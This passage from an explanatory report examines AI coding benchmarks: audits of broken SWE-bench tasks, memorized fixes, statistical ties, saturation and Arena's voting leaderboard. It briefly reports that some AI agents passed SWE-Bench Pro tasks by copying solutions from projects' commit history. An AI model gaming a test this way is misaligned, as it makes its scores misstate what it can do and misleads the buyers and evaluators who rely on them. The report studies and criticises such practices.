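Renaming did the most damage of any single change, so the models probably did worse partly because they no longer recognized famous open-source projects, rather than because they could no longer recall particular answers. A company's private code is much like the disguised code, so its developers may find that a model solves fewer problems than the benchmark suggests. The model may also cost more to run, since the models read 2.4 to 3.6 times as much text when they worked on disguised code.

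### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, and published its answer in February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The auditors took 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4%:

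- 49 tasks (35.5%) had tests that were too narrow and insisted on details of the human repair that the description didn't mention
- 26 tasks (18.8%) had tests that were too wide and checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a model often failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. The real share could be higher, partly because choosing tasks this way tends to leave out tests that are too easy to pass. Even 16.4% is a poor result for a set that OpenAI created in 2024 specifically to exclude unfair tasks, with three developers checking each one.

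One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a project that checks Python code for mistakes. A user reported that pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of code, ignored type hints, which are notes that specify what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who fixed this put part of the repair into a new function called get_annotation. The tests import that function by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. If a model fixes the fault but gives its function another name, the test file crashes before checking anything, and the model fails.

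OpenAI's example of a wide test is a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The human programmer had fixed three faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Contamination can help a model pass such tests. In a task from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, the tests require a new option called edit_only. The description doesn't explicitly ask for this option, so a programmer working only from the description would have little reason to pick that name. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning cites Django's release notes from memory as the source of edit_only, dating the option to version 4.1 or 4.2.

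GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, those account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. OpenAI does not show that the model solved all 31 from memory, and it could have solved some by guessing a function name correctly.

A model that remembers the repair and a model that works it out would both pass a fair task. On the pylint task, the model that remembers the repair passes, while the other probably fails, even if it is better at programming. Faulty tests can therefore raise a model's rank because it has seen more of the answers. The ranking would still be usable if they lowered every model's score equally.

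OpenAI also tested whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks. For each task, it gave another model, GPT-5, the description, the human-written fix and the tests, then allowed it 15 turns to draw out any memorized details from the model being tested. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer.

All three models recalled reference fixes. GPT-5.2 produced the exact change to Django's login code from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from an astronomy library word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the problem and the fix from only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples rather than a count for each model, so a buyer can't tell from the exercise which model's score had gained the most from recall.

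OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probes had found fewer and milder cases of leakage in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### The audit of its replacement

The recommendation lasted five months, until OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported in July 2026 that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

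This time the audit began with the whole public set. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

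The engineers' review and the agent review overlapped in 74% of cases on the kind of fault a task had. This figure does not measure how often the five engineers agreed with each other. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming their own opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and some of those may be broken too.

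The first audit had found many of the same kinds of fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space while the hidden test required two. Other task descriptions pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks.

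The top score of 80.3% looks odd given these numbers. It amounts to 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes came from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for up to 69 of them. At least 36 must have come from tasks with over-strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. Those passes may include good guesses and remembered or copied fixes.

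Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June, a month before OpenAI's second audit. The reason, according to The Decoder, was that some models had copied the solution from a project's commit history, its record of past changes. When another test replaced SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. A team using the index to choose between the two agents that month could have reached opposite conclusions a few days apart, though neither product had changed.

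Artificial Analysis now uses a language model to check for copied solutions on Terminal-Bench. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the model reads the full record of every successful attempt and changes the score to zero if the agent obtained the solution from outside. An agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task itself keeps its points.

### What laboratories say about their own scores

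AI companies know about the issue and mention it in small print. In a November 2026 essay on coding leaderboards, Ganhotra found such notes in two launches from that year. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score and wrote that laboratories had noted "evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that its screening had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

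Ganhotra objects that the companies still publish the scores. That seems a little harsh on Anthropic, which, according to SWE Atlas, excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores. A score on the remaining problems is more useful to a buyer than a general warning, but it depends on Anthropic's own screening and may not be comparable with a rival's score on the full set.

Ganhotra's complaint about in-house benchmarks is stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement included no results for other companies' models and didn't describe the tasks or how anyone had checked them. In May, the coding company Cursor promoted a model with scores on its own CursorBench. These scores might show that a company's new model beats its old one, but a buyer can't use them to compare suppliers.

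### Fresh questions and private tests

The most direct remedy for leaked questions is to write new ones. DeepSWE, which replaced SWE-Bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, consists of 113 coding tasks that the data company Datacurve wrote from scratch. Epoch AI explains that nobody has added the solutions to the public projects, so they are not in the commit histories. Agents also work without internet access. The graders check how the finished program behaves, so a model should not fail for choosing a different function name.

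Datacurve also has a commercial reason to criticize older tests. It argues in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* that benchmarks built from GitHub history mostly contain small tasks that models have already seen. OpenAI doesn't sell DeepSWE, and its audits support the claim that models have already seen the tasks.

Copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that detection methods can only find past contamination, so a clean result today doesn't guarantee that the next model will be uncontaminated. Testers therefore have to keep replacing their questions, which is expensive and makes old and new scores hard to compare. For example, the code-writing part of Artificial Analysis's coding index has used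 SWE-Bench Pro, two versions of DeepSWE and two versions of FrontierCode since May 2026, so an agent's score from the spring is little help in comparing it with one tested in November.

Testers can make questions last longer by keeping them private. Tests with private questions or answers now make up about 60% of Artificial Analysis's main index, the first time they have been the majority. Private tests can still become too easy for the best models. Angulo and colleagues also argue that secrecy blocks only the first route to contamination, copies of the questions themselves. Suppose a hospital consortium writes a secret test from published case reports. The questions may never leak, but the case reports are probably already in the training data, so a model can answer from memory questions that were meant to test its reasoning.

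Private tests also require trust in their owners, because outsiders can't inspect the questions for faults like those in the two SWE-bench sets. FrontierCode makes up a third of Artificial Analysis's coding index and is also part of its main index. It belongs to Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) says the test grew out of building and deploying Devin. That experience may well make the tasks more realistic, but it also means that a company with a coding agent to sell sets the standard for judging such agents. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, which is some protection, but it uses Cognition's tasks, grading criteria and checks for copying.

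Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, raise a related worry about companies that both sell training data to AI developers and rank their models. Scale AI, for example, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while publishing a leaderboard that included them. Even an honest company might use the same experts to write training data and judge answers, and those experts could prefer models that had learned their style.

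To estimate the effect, Bansal and Maini used two language models as stand-ins for two companies' experts. They trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o was almost evenly split, choosing the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time. On a chess-style rating scale, the Claude-trained copy led by 81 points when Claude judged and trailed by 7 when GPT-4o judged. The experiment used no human experts, and a test scored by running code would be less exposed to this bias. Still, a buyer using a leaderboard that depends on expert opinion should find out whether the judges also produce training data for any of the companies on it.

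### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. Beside each score, the publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks were cleaner than the rest, the model would get a second score on those alone. The same rules would cover companies' internal benchmarks.

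OpenAI published the share of broken tasks in each benchmark it audited but, as Ganhotra points out, did not release its verdict on every task. Anyone who had those verdicts and the models' task-by-task results could recalculate the scores on the sound tasks and see whether the ranking changed. For now, a buyer knows that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken but not which models gained from that.

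An audit trail that publicly lists the details hidden tests require would help future models pass those tests, so it suits a benchmark that testers are retiring better than one they still use. Auditing a private test would require showing the questions to someone independent.

Disclosure is also hard to standardise. Angulo and colleagues designed a short form on which testers record the groups of tasks tested, the effort allowed to the model, the precautions against contamination and whether the questions had been regenerated. Testers can answer "unknown". The researchers then had two outside readers apply the scheme behind the form to 41 model reports and evaluation papers. None of the documents dealt with every route of contamination, and only 13% gave the effort allowed. But the two readers often disagreed about what a document had disclosed or needed to disclose. Their median agreement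 was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Buyers can still ask a vendor for the details that matter most to them. For a coding score, they should ask whether the tasks are newer than the model's training data, whether the model could reach the internet or the project's later history, and what it scored after the tester removed the suspect tasks. If the vendor can't answer, a lead of a few points on that benchmark is a poor reason to prefer its model.

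## Saturated benchmarks and statistical ties

A lead of a few points can mean very little, even when a benchmark has sound tasks and no leaks. Scores would differ slightly on another set of equally good tasks, and another model might lead. This matters most near the top of a leaderboard, where many strong models have similar scores.

### How far a score could move by chance

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, study a copy of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from 27 February 2026. The two best entries had each solved 79.2% of the 500 tasks, or 396. (Some of those tasks are faulty, but the arithmetic would be the same on a sound set.)

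Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that the designers could have used. The standard error is the typical distance between a score on one such sample and the score on the whole pool. When each task is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

Here *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of tasks. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 75.6% to 82.8%. A model that scores one point lower has solved five fewer tasks, and its score is well inside that range.

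This error matters to buyers because they need a model to fix new bugs, and programmers fixed the 500 in the benchmark years ago. Someone who cared only about those 500 tasks could ignore it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares that situation to a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those questions.

Scores on smaller tests have larger standard errors. GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents in the Artificial Analysis index, has 100 tasks, and the leading model scored 33%. If the model attempted each task once, that score has a standard error of about 4.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 42%.

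The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and it understates the error when they come in groups. MGSM, for example, has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in Swahili too, so the 2,500 questions contain less information than 2,500 separate problems would. When Miller allowed for the groups in the results of Anthropic's models, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

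Mistakes of this kind may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A buyer who has only two models' published scores has to combine the standard errors of both. If each model scores near 79% on 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.6 points. A lead therefore has to reach about 5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

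A paired comparison, which matches the two models' results task by task, can detect smaller differences. Some tasks are easy for every strong model and others are hard for all of them, so a sample with many easy tasks raises both scores and hardly changes the difference between them. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed show which is better.

Suppose model A leads model B by one percentage point, or five tasks, on a single run of 500 pass-or-fail tasks. If only one of the models passed on 85 of those tasks, A passed 45 of them and B passed 40, a split that a fair coin could easily produce. The strongest evidence for A would be if the results differed on only five tasks and A passed all five. But five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even then the lead just misses significance at the 5% level, and every other pattern of results also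 fails this test.

Miller gives a general formula for the standard error of a paired difference:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and *r* is the correlation between their results across the tasks. If *r* is 0, pairing doesn't reduce the standard error of the difference, which stays at 2.6 points. If *r* is 0.5, the error falls to 1.8 points, the same as for a single score.

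Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured this error for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that it is usually about the same as the error for a single score. Buyers can therefore use the single-score error as a rule of thumb without seeing the individual answers, provided both models took the same test. The table applies this rule to models that score around 80%.

| Tasks in the benchmark | Standard error of one score | Lead needed, same tasks | Lead needed, different tasks |
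|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 11.1 points | 15.7 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 7.8 points | 11.1 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 2,500 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |

Wang's measurements cover only tests scored as right or wrong and don't account for grouped tasks, so these leads are minimums for a benchmark like MGSM.

Testers can detect even smaller differences between models by running each model several times. Some of the noise in a score comes from the choice of tasks, and some comes from the model, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging over several attempts reduces only the second kind, but Wang found that this is usually the larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, two models that score around 50% need to be 11 points apart to be told apart by their overall scores alone. Pairing the answers reduces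 the required gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Counting benchmark wins is an unreliable way to choose a model. Miller imagines a buyer who needs coding and mathematics choosing between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on MATH, a set of 5,000 problems. Dreadnought has more wins and wider margins, but the standard errors of its two leads are 2.1 and 1.7 points, so both could be due to chance. Galleon's lead is the only clear one, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

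Real comparisons often end in statistical ties. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request, a task many companies give to chatbots. Paired tests on 500 requests showed no significant difference between any two of the top five models.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Nine models make 36 pairs, and at the 5% level one or two of those would look different by chance even if all the models were equally good. After a correction for this, five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant and three were not, so a ranking can contain both real differences and ties.

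A buyer's own test is just as subject to noise, and usually smaller. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, combines public datasets with internal ones that are closer to the work of government offices. On the public datasets alone, 26% of neighbouring models were distinguishable for summarising and 24% for answering questions. With the internal datasets included, the figures fell to 18% and 5%. Some of the internal datasets have as few as 40 examples, compared with more than 800 in the public ones, and every dataset counts equally towards the score. The internal tasks may still be the better guide to which models suit a government office, but a buyer would need many more of them to choose between models with similar scores.

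A leaderboard can show its ties. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks models on choosing the right meaning of a word in context, gives the range of positions each leading system could plausibly hold and treats the top systems as a band. Wang recommends that leaderboards publish every model's result on every task, because a single error bar per model can't show how reliably two particular models differ.

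### When a benchmark no longer separates the leaders

Ties become more common as models improve. *SimGuide* (2026) compares several ways of telling an AI agent about its user's preferences, and runs the same benchmark with three models. The benchmark showed a clear difference between methods in all five comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B and in three with GPT-4o. It showed one in only two with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Claude had perfect scores on most tasks under several methods.

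A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition, that the best scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the leaders are tied well below that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model might still pull ahead.

They measure saturation with an index from 0 to 1:

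1. Take the gap between the first and fifth scores, *s₁* − *s₅*.
2. Estimate the standard error of that gap as √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m), where *m* is an "effective" number of tasks.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get *R*.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large.

They call an index of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

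The researchers make the unusual choice of setting *m* to the square root of the real number of tasks, so a benchmark with 500 tasks counts as if it had about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and this keeps the largest ones from dominating the results. The choice has a large effect. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from February 2026, the first score was 79.2% and the fifth was 76.8%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Akhtar and colleagues recorded 99.2% and 98.2%.

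| Benchmark | Tasks counted | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 22 (square root) | 12.4 points | 0.19 | 0.96 | Very high |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 (all) | 2.6 points | 0.92 | 0.43 | Moderate |
| MATH-500 | 22 (square root) | 3.4 points | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 (all) | 0.7 points | 1.40 | 0.14 | Low |

The square root greatly exaggerates the noise in a 500-task test. But counting every task gives MATH-500 a "low" saturation label, even though the top five models each get at most nine questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues found that, across all their benchmarks, the choice had little effect on the order from most to least saturated (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring any one of them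 saturated.

A buyer can ignore the label and use *R* calculated over all the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, *R* is 0.92, so the first and fifth entries are less than one standard error apart, and a buyer can't tell from the published scores alone which is better.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions to avoid leaks, has an index of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%. A buyer could misread that index as meaning that models have solved the benchmark, when the leaders still miss about a fifth of it.

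### How widespread saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most from the reports that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish with their models. They rated 29 as high or very high, including 14 as very high. Counting every task could only reduce those numbers, because it makes the estimated noise smaller and the index lower. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends on this index, and a stricter index would give a lower one.

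Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), but this trend was not statistically significant. In an analysis that considered all the benchmarks' properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, which gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores, but a larger test can still detect smaller differences.

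The researchers expected private tests to take longer to saturate than public ones, but found no meaningful difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. There is still good reason to doubt that it helps much, because keeping questions private makes them harder to memorise but doesn't add tasks or stop models from getting better at them. Multiple-choice and free-form tests also had similar levels of saturation, in a more balanced comparison of 28 benchmarks of one kind and 31 of the other.

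When a benchmark saturates, developers often stop reporting it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, while Indian models had their strongest results on those tests. To compare the two groups, a buyer has to run the same test on both or find someone who has. A missing score doesn't prove that the model would have done well, since a developer may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because the result was unflattering.

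A saturated benchmark can still help rule models out. *EvalSafetyGap* describes such tests as coarse filters, which can separate weak models from strong ones but can't rank the strong ones.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

If twenty equally good models take the same test, luck will spread their scores out, and the model that comes first will almost certainly have had good luck. It would probably score lower on a new set of tasks. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder had often overestimated the oil the most.

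Xu and colleagues simulated a 500-task test of two models whose true success rates were 50% and 50.5%. The winning score averaged 51.5%, but the winner's true rate averaged only 50.3%. The weaker model came first 43% of the time. When the true gap was ten points, luck added almost nothing to the winner's score.

To estimate this advantage on a real leaderboard, the researchers use a bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. They draw *m* tasks at random from the benchmark's *N* tasks, allowing repeats, and rank the models on those tasks alone. They then compare the winner's score in the draw with the same model's score on the full benchmark. They do this 5,000 times and average the differences:

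estimated inflation = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the draw − same model's score on all N tasks)

For SWE-bench Verified, each draw has m = 268 of the N = 500 tasks. Scores on fewer tasks vary more, so the factor √(m/N) scales the result down to match the full test. Draws of 500 tasks would give too much weight to small gaps on the published leaderboard and underestimate the effect of chance.

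The same calculation works for second place, third place and so on. The researchers subtract each position's estimate from the score there, which changes how well a buyer should expect the winner to do, but they keep the models in the same order.

The method was tested by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, 200 times, picking the winner on one half and checking its score on the other. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error on any one simulated leaderboard fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the bias, but the winner's true score is still uncertain by more than a point.

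### What the SWE-bench Verified ranking can support

Correcting for an estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers the two entries tied at 79.2% to 78.3%. Their lead is also fragile, since they came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, compared with 26.4% for the third-place entry.

Xu and colleagues give each entry a rank interval, the range of positions that covers the middle 80% of its results across the draws. Both leaders have an interval from first to sixth. The researchers then work down the table and group entries into tiers, adding each one to the current tier as long as all the members' intervals share at least one position. The leading tier has 13 of the 173 entries.

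Each entry on this leaderboard combines a model with a harness. Both leading entries used Claude 4.5 Opus, and the next two used Doubao-Seed-Code and Gemini 3 Pro. Three more entries tied at 76.8%, one of them with Claude 4.5 Opus in a different harness and another with the older Claude 4 Sonnet. On this evidence, at least three models besides Claude 4.5 Opus belong on a company's shortlist, and a company that read only the top line would miss them.

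The size of the leading tier, 13 entries, depends on the method. It grows to 29 if the intervals cover 99% of the draws. It shrinks to four if the researchers instead allow for tasks from the same software project being easier or harder together. They treat this last result as a stress test because the tasks come from only 12 projects. The estimated inflation hardly changed under this test, so it is a more dependable finding than the size of the tier.

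Many new records are set by smaller margins than this. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The comparison is rough, since the estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard and the earlier records were inflated too. But a new record by half a point on this test gives a buyer almost no reason to switch.

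Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was more than one point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, more than one entry shared the leading tier. Six examples show the variety:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 3.86 | 19 |
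| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, prompts from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 0.09 | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for tests with only 50 tasks. An airline using the Tau2 ranking to choose a customer-service model would find five of the seven candidates in the leading tier. In the telecom version, one model is alone in the leading tier with 98.25%, so a very high score doesn't always mean a tie. But that result is less secure than it looks, because the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points when the researchers allowed for three groups of related problems.

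Larger tests reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the inflation to half a point and about 10,000 to reduce it to a quarter of a point. Keeping the tasks private wouldn't help, since the inflation comes from luck in the sample, not from leaks. The correction also doesn't address leaked answers or tasks that don't resemble the buyer's work.

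### What a buyer can do with a tie

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation isn't bad in itself. If a test measures the right thing and the best models score close to its ceiling, the most likely explanation is that they can do the task. A buyer who needs that task done can then choose among the leaders by price, speed or where they run.

A test may find no significant difference between two models only because it was too small to detect one. To address this, an equivalence test requires the tester to decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out a gap that large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applies this method to people's ratings of open-ended answers in six subject areas. All 28 pairs among the top eight models were equivalent within five percentage points, even after the researchers left out the most extreme rater.

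Wang's rule of thumb gives a rough idea of when a public benchmark can show that two models are equivalent. On 500 tasks, two models that score around 80% and are within about two points of each other are equivalent to within five points. On 50 tasks, even identical scores can't establish this because there is too much noise. A one-point gap can therefore be good evidence that two models are interchangeable for that kind of work, but only if the test is large.

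The five-point limit has to suit the job. It may be fine for drafting emails that somebody will read before sending, but at a success rate of around 95%, a five-point drop could mean one error in ten tasks instead of one in twenty. Buyers should apply the same test to small accuracy gains on charts of accuracy against cost before they pay more for the next model up.

Two models with the same average may also be good at different things. Xu and colleagues point out that entries with equal scores can have solved different tasks. A buyer should therefore look at the results on the tasks closest to its own work, though a score based on fewer tasks has a larger error.

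Correct answers can differ in quality. METR found that project maintainers judged GPT-5's code weaker than that of Anthropic models with similar pass rates. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to use such differences by comparing models' responses only on questions they have answered correctly. In a check on 16 recent models, these pairwise comparisons predicted overall ability better than a baseline did. The advantage shrank when the researchers kept only the questions that more of the strongest models could solve. Buyers can do something similar on a small scale by taking a task that every shortlisted model has passed and asking the staff who would use the results which model's output they would rather work with.

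## Leaderboards built from users' votes

Arena, the best-known voting leaderboard, also ranks models by asking people which output they prefer. It launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. According to Arena, by June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users, who had cast over 82 million votes. With that many votes, chance affects the results less than on a 50-task benchmark. But a buyer still needs to know whether the voters' preferences match those of the buyer's own users, and whether all models are tested on equal terms.

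### How a vote becomes a rating

A visitor can vote for either of the two unnamed models' answers, for a tie, or for "both bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ignores any vote cast once the models' names are visible. Voters get no instructions on what makes an answer better.

Simply counting wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each language model a rating and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference *d* between two ratings:

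P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of the votes between them, since 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) is about 0.57.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

If a company switches to a model with a 50-point lead, 43 voters in 100 would still have preferred the old model's answer.

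The ratings also predict results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If A is 50 points above B and B is 50 points above C, A should beat C 64% of the time. This prediction holds only if voters judge every pair on similar prompts and by similar standards. The same votes could also produce different results under different ranking methods, according to University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), which describes a comparison of four such methods.

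Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. To calculate the best rank in the range, Arena counts only the rivals whose whole confidence interval is above the model's own. Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

Arena also filters votes for repeated prompts, prompts that try to make a model reveal its name, and people with abnormal voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of battle that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. It found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

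### The dispute over private testing

In April 2025, a team mostly from Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, accused the site of favoring a few large developers. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), combined several datasets covering 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model at once under code names, see the scores, and publish only the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories.

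Choosing the best of many versions raises the published score partly because voters really do like some versions more than others. The rest of the increase is luck, the same winner's curse that affects any leaderboard.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose model versions averaged 1200 points. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but their main text gives about 50 points from twenty. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more versions should increase the gain. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty averages 1.87. The first figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

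Arena objected that the researchers had picked this spread arbitrarily, so the simulation can't show how large the gain is on the real site. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. That estimate seems to include only the gain from a lucky score, which new votes will correct. New votes won't remove the advantage of having picked the version that voters like best.

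Arena's operators see no harm in that advantage. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a fair answer for a company that wants a popular chatbot, but it is less reassuring for a buyer who treats the rating as a measure of general ability or compares the best of 27 versions with a model that had only one.

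Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, to the live site without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who sees both scores can still publish the higher one.

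Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Based on the published intervals, that 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but one pair is not enough to estimate how much developers typically gain.

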